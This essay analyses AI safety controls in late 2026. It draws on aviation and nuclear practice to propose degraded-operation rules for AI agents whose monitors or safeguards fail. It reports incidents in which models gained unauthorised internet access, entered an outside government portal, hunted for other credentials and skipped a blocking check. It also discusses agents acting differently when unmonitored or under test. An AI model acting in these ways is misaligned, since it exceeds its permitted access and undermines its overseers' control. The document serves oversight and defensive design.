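On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and paused their use with tools. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day halt ending on 1 October. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed, which needs confirmation from OpenAI's own incident report.

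Training resumed on 1 October in a defined, reduced form, which comes close to dispatching an aircraft with an item inoperative. OpenAI no longer trusted its ability to police a live internet connection, so it replaced the connection with stored copies of web pages, which made most of the work possible. Only authorised agents can communicate with one another.

The weak point is the vague condition for ending the restriction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company did not describe those safeguards. The FAA rejects MEL wording this vague. A usable condition might require that test agents try to break out for a set number of weeks without succeeding.

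OpenAI's testing shows why a written restriction needs checking. After the July incident, the company cut back the connections through which models might reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents the company set to attack its own systems found vulnerabilities giving limited internet access in almost all of these remaining services. As with the valves at Three Mile Island, the restriction was in force on paper but incomplete in practice.

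NDTV reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system and found several new vulnerabilities. They could tell OpenAI and the public what they had found, but that is a weaker power than the NRC's, whose permission a licensee needs before restarting a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, while the halt was in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case like those ONR expects of nuclear plants. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour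 that nobody predicted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

The proposal is more concrete than that phrase suggests. A detailed Chinese account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes these elements:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond to it.
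- Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security hole, staff must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The last item works like LCO 3.0.3, the general shutdown rule. Losing the argument for safety triggers it, even if no entry covers the particular fault. The automatic pause is stricter than the nuclear rule in one respect, because a reactor's specifications rely on people to begin the shutdown when a Completion Time expires.

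The rule has no middle level like the 72 hours that a reactor gets for one failed cooling train. Under the proposal, staff would have to decide whether the safety case still held after either a small hole in one sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) or the loss of all monitoring, with no graded responses prepared. They would have to judge the severity of the problem while a very expensive run stood idle or continued. A safety case could solve this by stating which safeguards its argument depends on and what follows from losing each one.

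The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use inside or outside the company. So they don't cover a safeguard that breaks while customers are using the system.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at about this time. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and staying within the scope users had authorised. The decision is closer to refusing an aircraft a type certificate than to grounding one with a fault, because the model had never been fit for service.

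### Control Room

In November OpenAI described a system that can stop any model working in its research infrastructure. Every job gets an identifier from a central service called Control Room. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that identifier is still valid. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system cancels its identifier. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

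OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that output ends 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to temporarily storing permissions to handle the volume of requests, and says OpenAI hopes to remove it. Removing it would make little difference when people are still deciding whether to act, since 35 seconds is about 2% of the half-hour they have to clear an alert. It would matter more when the monitor stops the job directly. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, describes the monitor as another model that watches the one in training and can send the stop command.

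Control Room also has a rule for its own failure, which is to deny every request for output until it is working again. Among the companies' measures, this is the clearest example of deciding in advance what to do when safety equipment breaks. The Insider reported that it already applied to frontier research and would cover the rest within days.

A rule this simple is easy to follow and leaves little room for argument, and it is probably right for a component on which every other intervention depends. But an outage stops all the company's research at once, including harmless work, and the longer it lasts, the stronger the case for a temporary bypass will seem. OpenAI checks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider. It would help to decide in advance who, if anyone, may authorise a bypass, for which jobs and for how long.

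The published evidence on the system's performance comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many interventions followed false alarms. Raj adds that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, so the September proposal has at least partly become a requirement for running such jobs.

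### Layers without a minimum

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The company also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm.

It also relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when the model's behavior is less certain, it depends more on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the model's own alignment and the controls in the surrounding system become more important. Reactor specifications similarly vary their requirements by operating mode. A list of required safeguards for AI could vary by stage too. For example, a broken sandbox could stop all work during research but matter less for a model that already has approved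 internet access.

The post describes redundancy but doesn't specify how many layers must be working for a model to run, or how long it may keep running with one fewer. Without these limits, a company that loses a layer can cite the remaining ones as a reason to keep running the model, then do the same when it loses the next. The NRC calls the repair period a temporary relaxation of the single-failure criterion, a description that makes sense only because a plant has first committed to meeting that criterion.

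### Shared standards

By the end of the year the discussion had moved toward standards across companies. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body in early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report published on 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Under the proposal, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross one of these limits.

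The proposed test for the first limit concerns whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. The test resembles the first criterion for an LCO, which covers the instruments that warn a control room of trouble. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any security incident.

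OpenAI argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind others. It had paused its own work at some disadvantage to itself, without knowing whether its rivals held themselves to anything similar. The FAA's master lists solved a similar problem for airlines whose inspectors had set unequal rules.

### Proposals to borrow the aviation or nuclear model

There appears to be no published proposal to write an MEL or a set of LCOs for AI systems. One may exist in an unpublished company manual or draft standard, but the idea is not an established line of work.

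The nuclear comparison is common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Domestic safety regulation was one of the four areas she identified, alongside the early history of the technology, international security, and international institutions and agreements. She found that critics often object that AI differs too much from nuclear technology because it is used across the whole economy and is hard to detect. She replied that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings where copying nuclear policy directly would fail. This objection applies less to time limits on running with broken equipment than to arms control, because such limits depend only on an operator having several safeguards and being tempted to run without one.

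*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the system is. For more autonomous systems, it refers to keeping the AI consistent with a pre-determined change control and notification process, and notes that people may have less time to step in when something goes wrong. For a robot that handles material in a glovebox, it advises designers to plan for recovery from failure. The three agencies state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

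They also recommend pairing AI with the simplest technology that could stop an unknown failure from causing harm, and warn that the same AI system in several reactors could fail in all of them for the same reason. The warning also applies to AI companies' own safeguards. OpenAI's monitor is itself a model, and if it shares training data or methods with the model it watches, both may miss the same errors. To count the monitor as a separate layer, a company would need evidence that it catches what the first model gets wrong, just as a reactor operator must find out whether the second diesel generator has the same bad relay as the first.

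## Writing a degraded-operation specification for an AI agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI system that carries out engineers' tasks by reading files, running commands and changing code. The agent can reach the company's source code, its test servers and, with permission, the systems that serve customers. Hundreds of copies run at once and together take 200,000 actions a day, where an action is a single command, file change or network request. The company has six safeguards on the agent, and one of them stops working.

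The specification below illustrates how the company could have decided beforehand what to do. The company and its limits are fictional.

### A sample specification

The table uses two defined states. In restricted mode, agents may take at most 10,000 actions a day, 5% of the normal number, and may not do anything that staff could not undo, such as deleting stored data or publishing outside the company. In the stopped state, the model produces no more output, staff have cancelled the agents' credentials (the keys that let them into other systems), and unfinished work is kept in a separate copy of the code.

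| Safeguard | Operative when | If it fails | Time limit | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor, a second model that checks each action before it runs | It stops an obviously forbidden test action every 10 minutes, and at least 180 of 200 varied ones every week | Restricted mode, automatically | 4 hours | Stopped |
| Network filter, which blocks unapproved addresses | Hourly test connections to forbidden addresses fail on every route out | No outside connections; agents use stored copies | 3 days | Stopped |
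| Human approval queue for high-risk actions | Reviewers catch most planted bad requests, and nobody handles more than 50 a shift | Requests wait; nobody may grant standing permission | None | Requests keep waiting |
| Activity log | A marker sent every minute appears in a store that agents cannot alter | Agents may only read files and edit their own copy of the code | 4 hours | Stopped |
| Credential revocation | Staff cancel a test key daily, and every system refuses it within a minute | No new sessions and no access to customer systems | 1 hour | Stopped, by cutting off the model's output first |
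| Weaker fallback model | It has passed the current tests with the current tools in the past 30 days | No upgrade of the main model | 10 days | Restricted mode |

The fallback is an older, less capable model that staff can switch to if they find a fault in the main one. Without it, they would have to either stop all work or keep running a model they no longer trust.

Only the monitor's limit comes from a calculation, and the rest are judgements.

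Each safeguard counts as operative only while it passes its tests. Aviation's rule, which presumes that equipment works unless someone knows of a fault, would work badly for an agent because a monitor that has started approving everything looks the same as one with nothing to block. The ten-minute test detects complete failure, and the weekly test detects worsening performance. The weekly test would almost always pass a monitor that stops 95% of harmful actions and fail one that stops 83%.

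Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, draws a similar distinction between operability, defined by fixed requirements, and functionality, defined by the probability that a system does its job. He also recommends running a simple conventional system alongside the AI to take over when the risk rises. The network filter and credential revocation in the table are the closest to such a system, because neither depends on a model's judgement. His paper is conceptual and contains no failure data.

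Under a general rule, the agents stop if two safeguards are out together or no row covers the fault. Six safeguards make only 15 pairs, so the company could study every pair and write entries for the harmless ones. That would be impractical for an airliner's list. If a safeguard is behaving oddly, like the heater in Madrid, and not just off, staff must find the cause before using the table.

Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database can do damage, so the company needs a tested way to reverse a half-finished change without the agent's help.

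### How long the agent can run without its monitor

Assume that the agent attempts something harmful once per million actions, that the monitor stops 95% of those attempts, and that the company will accept 0.02 extra harmful events from one outage.

Agents then attempt 0.2 harmful actions a day. When the monitor is working, 0.01 a day get through, or one every 100 days. An outage lets all of them through, which adds 0.19 a day. The budget is 0.02 harmful actions, the number expected in two ordinary days. Dividing it by 0.19 gives an allowed outage of 0.105 days, or about two and a half hours. A risk-informed Completion Time is calculated the same way, with core damage in place of harmful actions.

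Cutting the number of actions makes the budget last longer:

Time in days = 0.02 / (0.2 × share of normal volume − 0.01)

| Share of normal volume | Harmful events a day without the monitor | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.1 | 5.3 hours |
| 25% | 0.05 | 12 hours |
| 10% | 0.02 | 2 days |
| 5% | 0.01 | No limit |

At 5% of normal volume, the unmonitored agents do no more expected harm than monitored agents do on a normal day.

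The one-in-a-million rate is a guess. If the true rate is 100 times higher, the agents attempt 20 harmful actions a day, and at full volume they use up the budget in about 90 seconds, which is too little time to call a meeting. The 5% cap would still hold the risk at its normal level, because a higher rate raises the harm with and without the monitor in the same proportion. A company that doesn't know how often its agents misbehave should therefore rely on the cap rather than the two and a half hours.

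The cap reduces risk as intended only if the remaining actions are no more dangerous than average. If staff used their 10,000 actions for the most urgent work on customer systems, the risk could be well above normal. Restricting the kind of action may work better than restricting the number. Suppose a tenth of the actions, such as commands that reach shared systems, carry nine-tenths of the danger. Barring only those would leave 0.02 harmful events a day, the same as cutting the total volume by 90%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division in the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without a check, while a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, examines shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

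Counting actions would also be more accurate than counting hours, because the budget covers about 21,000 actions. If the agents did all their day's work in eight hours, the budget would last 50 minutes. Some category A entries similarly count flight hours instead of days.

A time limit doesn't help if a single command can do enormous damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Restricted mode therefore bars irreversible actions immediately. A program has to switch it on because the agents take more than two actions a second.

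Staff may also not notice immediately that the monitor has failed. With a test every ten minutes, a complete failure goes undetected for five minutes on average. At full volume, those five minutes use about 3% of the budget at the assumed rate, but more than three times the budget if the true rate is 100 times higher.

### Replacing the monitor with people

The company might want people to approve every action that continues in restricted mode. At one minute each, approving 10,000 actions would take 167 hours. That would require about 21 reviewers, each making about 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Approving all 200,000 actions would require about 417 reviewers.

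Anthropic's August 2026 article reports the most direct measurement of how well people review an agent's requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked their permission before running commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer handling one request a minute would reach 50 within an hour. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

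Nearly all the protection in restricted mode comes from the cap. At 13.6%, the 21 reviewers would reduce harm from 0.01 events a day to 0.0086. The company could instead use reviewers to raise the cap without exceeding the normal risk, but only to about 11,600 actions, and it would then need 24 reviewers.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so engineers protecting their own customers' systems might do better. Real users approve 97% of such requests, which is consistent with the finding but doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless.

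In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens as reviewers tire. In one version of his model, a reviewer judges the first 50 requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. Over 480 requests, this reviewer would catch about 32% of harmful actions. Keeping every reviewer within their first 50 requests would take 200 reviewers instead of 21.

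When Turan sent every action in his test set to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When he sent only the riskiest 72%, 22% got through, because the reviewer spent less effort on harmless requests. This result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and he calls for a study of real people to check it. The curve may overstate how well reviewers catch dangerous actions, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

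Reviewers in ordinary work also give less attention as the volume grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. As AI wrote more of the code, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have made up for the lost attention, human review may never have caught much, or the defects may not have appeared yet. A company that watched only its reversal rate would not have noticed that human review was weakening.

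Reviews may not happen at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Using AI reviewers does not necessarily reduce the workload either. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the extra volume that AI authors create, although a survey correlation cannot establish the cause.

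Even experienced reviewers may miss errors when the monitor fails. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts who work with accurate automation check less for themselves, and so miss more errors when it fails. The company would be asking people to take over at the point when the monitor has failed.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A reviewer asked to approve "run this script" cannot judge the request without reading the script.

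Companies can make human approval more useful in several ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses the riskiest tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, excluding reviewers who benefit from an approval, and dropping targets that reward volume.

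Reviewers could also approve plans instead of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the plan rejections will be about taste, not safety, but they suggest that people read plans. If one plan covered 100 actions and took ten minutes to check, two reviewers could cover all 10,000 actions. The agent could still depart from an approved plan, so software would have to compare each action with it.

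Whatever the company chooses, it needs evidence that reviewers are really checking what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly reviewers approve requests and how often they edit or reject them, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. The third row of the table uses planted requests for this reason. If reviewers fail the test, the queue is inoperative, even if it is fully staffed.

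### Failure rates that nobody knows

Pump failures are common enough for engineers to estimate how often a given type fails to start. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote in a 2024 paper that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Anthropic has since published miss rates for its classifier, which differ from test to test. The next table uses each rate in the sample calculation.

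| What the classifier had to catch | Missed | Harmful events a day with the monitor on | Time allowed without it at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 5% | 0.010 | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.011 | 2.5 hours |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an outside safety company | 7% | 0.014 | 2.6 hours |
| Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 11% | 0.022 | 2.7 hours |
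| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.034 | 2.9 hours |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so they don't all measure the same version. The tests also differ in what the classifier had to judge. In most of the real cases it missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. With only 52 real cases, the true rate of such misses could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A monitor's failure rate also depends on what the agents attempt, which may change from week to week, whereas a pump faces much the same demand each time it starts.

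In the last column, the worst monitor gets the longest time limit because its failure adds the least risk. A budget for added risk therefore rewards a poor safeguard unless something else sets a minimum standard. The weekly test is meant to set that standard. The monitor may do better on synthetic cases than on real ones, so the 200 test actions should include as many real actions as the company can collect.

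The rate of harmful attempts is just as uncertain, and it depends on what counts as harmful. In Turan's study, a language model judged 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. As the pragmatic reviewer, it called 87 of them safe, and as the cautious one, only 45. A specification should therefore name the forbidden actions rather than rely on a word like "risky".

This company can narrow the uncertainty by counting harmful attempts. If its agents took three million actions without one, which would take 15 days, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. If the rate were 100 times higher than that, the company would find out much sooner, because the monitor would block about 19 genuine attempts a day.

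They are hard to pick out. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use, and a monitor with that error rate would wrongly block 800 a day here. Sorting those at a minute each would take one to two reviewers, who would face the same fatigue as everyone else.

The three regulators' advice to pair AI with simple technology offers a way around the problem, because engineers may not need to know how often the AI fails if a conventional component limits what it can do. A network filter that allows only ten addresses prevents leaks to any other address, whatever the agent attempts. This approach works well against leaks but less well against damage to systems the agent must access to do its work, such as the company's own code.

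Valiaveedu proposes counting failures separately for different ranges of input, which would suit a monitor whose errors cluster in certain tasks. Since 2019, the US government's Idaho National Laboratory has been developing methods to estimate the failure probabilities of digital control systems in reactors, including failures from a common cause. Engineers are still working on such estimates for conventional digital equipment, so quick answers for AI are unlikely.

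### Faults that every copy shares

The calculation treats harmful actions as independent accidents, like pumps failing one at a time, but copies of one model share weaknesses. A misleading instruction in widely used code could cause hundreds of agents to make the same mistake within minutes.

Suppose a shared fault appears on one day in 1,000, and on that day one action in 1,000 is harmful. The average is still 0.2 harmful attempts a day, so the budget still allows the monitor to be off for two and a half hours. But all 200 attempts would come on one day, with none on the other 999. A working monitor would let about ten through. If it were off for two and a half hours that day, about 21 would get through in that time alone. The company would also have about a 69% chance of going a whole year without seeing the fault, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the fault is absent.

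Restricted mode makes the burst smaller but no less sudden. A rule that counts events across all the agents would help more. In the original example, where mistakes are independent, the monitor blocks three genuinely harmful attempts in one day only about once in 1,000 days. If three occur, they more likely have a shared cause, and the company should stop every agent until staff find it. Anthropic has a similar rule for single sessions. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the model and refers the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available. A company-wide rule would have to count only the clearest violations, because the 800 daily false alarms would otherwise trigger it constantly.

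Different safeguards can also fail together. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If human errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to spot. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would overestimate its protection.

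The company could measure how much the monitor shares the agent's blind spots by giving both models the same harmful requests and counting how often the monitor approves the ones the agent was willing to carry out.

### Agents that behave differently during an outage

An AI model can change its behavior after a safeguard fails, because it can read error messages and detect that nothing has been blocked for an hour. Aircraft equipment does not respond this way. A valve is no more likely to fail because somebody has deliberately switched off its backup, so EASA can consider the next worst failure without accounting for such a response.

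Some agents have already tried to get around obstacles. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that met an authentication error and started searching files for other access keys. Another found that a check was blocking a software release and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Neither case shows an agent taking advantage of a missing monitor, but the restrictions in the table create the same kind of obstacle. An agent that loses access to a system halfway through a task may look for another way in.

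If the rate of harmful attempts rose tenfold during an outage, the budget would last about 14 minutes at full volume. In restricted mode, the agents would attempt 0.1 harmful actions a day and the budget would last a little over five hours, which the table rounds down to a four-hour limit. If the company based the limit on the normal rate instead, it would be relying on the agents to behave the same whether or not the monitor was on.

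The company can test that assumption by running agents in an isolated copy of its systems with the monitor off. If they took 300,000 actions there without a harmful one, the rate of harmful actions would very probably be below ten in a million, the level the limit allows for after a tenfold rise. However, the model might recognise the test and behave differently.

The software that runs the agents can reduce the opportunity by enforcing the cap without telling the model why it has slowed down. Staff can also end sessions that depend on a lost service instead of leaving agents to work around it. Hiding the reason won't always work, because a capable agent may infer the outage from what it can still do.

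### New versions

AI models change much faster than airliner systems, each of which may change only a few times over decades of service. During He and colleagues' study, three new frontier models came out, in September and November 2025 and February 2026. The company's records didn't show which model each developer was using, so nobody could have matched a fault to a model version from those records alone.

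In the example, the company expects one harmful event to get past the monitor every 100 days. If it changes models every two or three months, it will often replace a model before seeing one, so its record of actual harm will mostly describe earlier models.

Test results become outdated just as quickly. Anthropic's August article compared its automatic checks with a rival product from OpenAI, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. The three nuclear regulators also said that when an AI system keeps adapting in use, an earlier confirmation of its performance can soon become obsolete.

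The specification can handle this if it defines components by function instead of version. A new monitor from any developer is operative once it passes the 200-action test, which takes hours instead of months. A new main model could start in restricted mode with the monitor on, which would limit expected harm to a twentieth of the normal amount if the new model were as safe as the old one. The log should record the version behind each action. These measures would not find a fault that appears once in several million actions, so the company would have to accept that risk with every upgrade or upgrade less often.

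### Deriving the entries from a safety case

The choice of six safeguards was also a judgement. A reactor's specifications come from its safety analysis, and the nearest equivalent for an AI system is a safety case. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

The company might argue that the agents will not leak customer data because they rarely try, the monitor stops most attempts, the filter blocks unapproved addresses, and the log lets staff find a leak and cancel the credentials involved. For each of these reasons, the company can ask whether the claim would still hold if that reason failed. If not, the safeguard needs a row in the table, with a restriction that makes the claim true again. This method resembles the NRC's third criterion, under which equipment on the primary success path gets an LCO.

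A degraded-operation specification works only if the safety case rests on particular safeguards. Feakins and colleagues argue that many safety cases for frontier AI instead justify releasing a model because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and not merely because aircraft don't crash in testing. A company can't fill in the table from a case built on clean test results, because it can't use that case to identify equipment whose loss would matter. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that links evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. Without that argument, staff could not tell whether a broken safeguard had undermined the claim.

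They would probably also object to the table itself. They oppose turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change throughout a system's life, and they are wary of splitting it into separate components. A row written for last year's agent could stay in force even though the argument for it no longer holds.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out fixed limits. An engineer on call at three in the morning can't re-argue a safety case and needs a rule that is already written. Reactor operators have the same need, so their specifications keep each rule separate from the recorded reasons for it. A company could do the same, and give each row an expiry date and a reference to the part of the safety case that supports it. When that part changes, the rows that depend on it would lapse until someone reviews them. The rule that two simultaneous failures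 stop the agents partly answers the worry about splitting, because it doesn't assume that the rows are independent.

Feakins and colleagues identify another gap: frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements. The 0.02 in the monitor's calculation does not come from any such regulation or standard. A company that chose 0.2 instead could run at full volume without a monitor for 25 hours and would violate no published standard.

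## Approving and enforcing an AI specification

An airline follows its MEL because it is illegal to fly with broken equipment that the MEL doesn't cover. No law requires the fictional company to follow its table. If its engineers let the agents run for a day without a monitor, they would only be breaking a company policy, which the company could quickly rewrite.

### No general prohibition

No AI law in force appears to prohibit running a system just because one of its safeguards is out of service. The EU AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, regulates high-risk uses closely, and requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that most AI falls into a fourth tier, minimal risk. The tiers depend on a system's purpose, not its condition. A coding agent would probably not be on the high-risk list.

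Article 26 of the Act comes closer to an aviation default by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions prohibited running the system without its monitor, an organisation that did so would break the law. But the provider decides whether to include that prohibition, and the duty to follow instructions begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

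Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55 to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. A regulator could argue that running without a monitor breaches these duties, but it would have to show that the remaining protection was inadequate, whereas an FAA inspector only has to compare the aircraft's log with its minimum equipment list.

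### Frameworks, contracts and insurance

A licence condition would be the most direct substitute, since a company that broke it could lose permission to operate. But neither the EU nor the United States licenses frontier models.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers a partial alternative by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that put a degraded-operation table in its framework would therefore be legally required to follow the table. It could still loosen the limits by publishing a new version with its reasons, whereas an airline's list cannot be less restrictive than the master list.

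A customer could also write the limits into a contract. A bank that buys a coding agent might require the supplier to stop it after four hours without a monitor, and reserve the right to inspect the logs and cancel the contract. This protects only the bank, not outsiders such as the Australian agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered in June 2026, though the agency had no part in the agent's task.

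Property insurers already use terms that resemble an MEL entry. Under a common American clause, the owner of a building loses fire cover by knowingly leaving the sprinklers off without telling the insurer. Under the standard wording, the owner need not give notice if a breakage shut the sprinklers off and they are working again within 48 hours. An insurer could withdraw cover in the same way when an AI agent runs beyond its time limit. The insurer would need loss records to set a price, though, and the largest AI companies may prefer to bear their own losses. The idea suits smaller firms that use agents more than it suits the companies that build them.

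### Who could approve and inspect

Several bodies have some power over AI companies, or soon will. None of them approves degraded configurations in advance.

| Body or rule | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information requests, model evaluations, market restrictions and fines | Powers in force since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Binding safety frameworks; new laws on AI auditing | SB 53 in force; auditing laws passed in 2026 |
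| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual third-party audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| White House accord | A pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to a company's staff and internal systems | Started at Anthropic; agreements signed at OpenAI |

The Commission has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Office sent the first formal information requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

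On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies were filing incident reports but that these gave no overall picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Officially, the Commission has only asked questions, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings in December or January.

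It has little capacity to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, about as many people as the NRC keeps on site at 18 nuclear plants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

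### Models that nobody has released

It is also unclear whether the Commission's powers cover the models that caused the trouble. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because the duties begin when a company places a model on the market.

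Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover models a company uses only internally, and points out that such a model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which may let it avoid part of the question.

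The dispute matters for a degraded-operation specification because developers have most reason to run a model with safeguards removed during research. American state law applies somewhat earlier. Huxiu notes that the Illinois law names development as well as deployment, but that its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. The law controls earlier stages indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual audits. An annual auditor could check whether the company had kept to its time limits, but would arrive too late to enforce them.

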